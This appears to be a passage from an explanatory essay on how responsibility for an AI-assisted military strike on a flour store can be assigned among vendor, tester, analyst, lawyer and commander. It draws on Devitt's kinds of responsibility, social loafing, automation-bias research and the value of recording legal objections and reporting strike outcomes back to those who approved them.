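Responsibility is diluted when each person points to another. When people share responsibility, each answers for a defined task, and together the tasks cover everything the decision depends on. The commander can be fully responsible for ordering the strike and the analyst fully responsible for leaving out a doubt, because sharing responsibility does not divide the blame between them.

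Devitt (2022) distinguishes five kinds of responsibility, which helps to separate these claims. Causal responsibility concerns what made the strike happen, moral responsibility concerns who is answerable for it, and legal responsibility concerns who is liable. Role responsibility concerns whose duty it was to act, and virtue responsibility concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The vendor's software helped cause the strike on the flour store, but that alone does not make the vendor legally liable. People may also have failed to do their jobs even if no one committed a crime. Role responsibility is the most useful kind for a headquarters, because the headquarters can assign roles before anything goes wrong.

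| Who | Task to answer for | Record that shows whether they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Disclose known faults and limits | Contract terms and fault reports |
| Tester | State which uses the tests cover | Test results, with untested uses listed |
| Analyst | Show why the trucks suggest rockets | Sources, dates and contrary evidence |
| Lawyer | Check that the facts answer the legal question | Questions, answers, reasons and conditions |
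| Commander | Decide, and make sure the conditions hold | Decision log, including any advice overruled |

The vendor is the hardest party to hold to its duties because it is outside the chain of command. Devitt argues that after an incident, society tends to punish the operators, while the people who build and maintain the systems face little accountability. She calls these operators "cooked apples", meaning decent people whom an institution has put in a position where they cannot decide well. A lawyer who must review 1,000 files without knowing the system's error rate could be one. A force can reduce this unfairness by requiring disclosure in the vendor's contract and by investigating whoever set the workload as well as the person who signed the approval.

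More reviewers do not necessarily make a strike safer. Suppose five people check independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error. Together they catch about 83 per cent of errors. If each relaxes because four others are checking, and the individual chance drops to 5 per cent, they catch only about 23 per cent, fewer than one careful person would. Psychologists call this slackening social loafing, and Cummings cites it as a reason to involve as few people as possible in a decision. A force could also keep all five but give them different questions, so that nobody can assume someone else has already answered theirs.

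Requiring people to explain their decisions seems to reduce errors. In a study of simulated flight that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from automation bias and performed better overall. They weren't lawyers and no lives depended on them, but the result is a good reason to make an adviser write "rocket storage rests on one phone call; second translation requested", and not just "Legal: yes". Written reasons also show the commander the weak point, which makes it harder to treat the approval as a buffer against responsibility.

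In Baker's view, if a judge advocate advises that a strike is unlawful and the commander proceeds, "the commander owns it now". That works only if the objection is recorded. James McPherson, a former top Navy lawyer, told the same audience that if he thought a commander was receiving unsound advice, he would document it himself. When a more senior office overrides an adviser, the file should include both opinions and name the person who chose between them. Otherwise, anyone who reviews the strike later will see that it had legal approval but not that a lawyer opposed it.

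Someone with the power to act on these records also has to read them. The Pentagon's law of war directive already requires leaders to have measures for dealing with violations, including retraining, punishment and rewriting procedures. After the strike on the flour store, investigators could use the file to find the missing step, and the headquarters could send the result to everyone who had approved the target. The lawyer would then learn that the watchman had died and that "the long ones" were roof beams. A lawyer who never hears how a strike turned out has little chance to learn from it and stays distant from its consequences, much as Milgram's volunteers were separated from the person in the next room.
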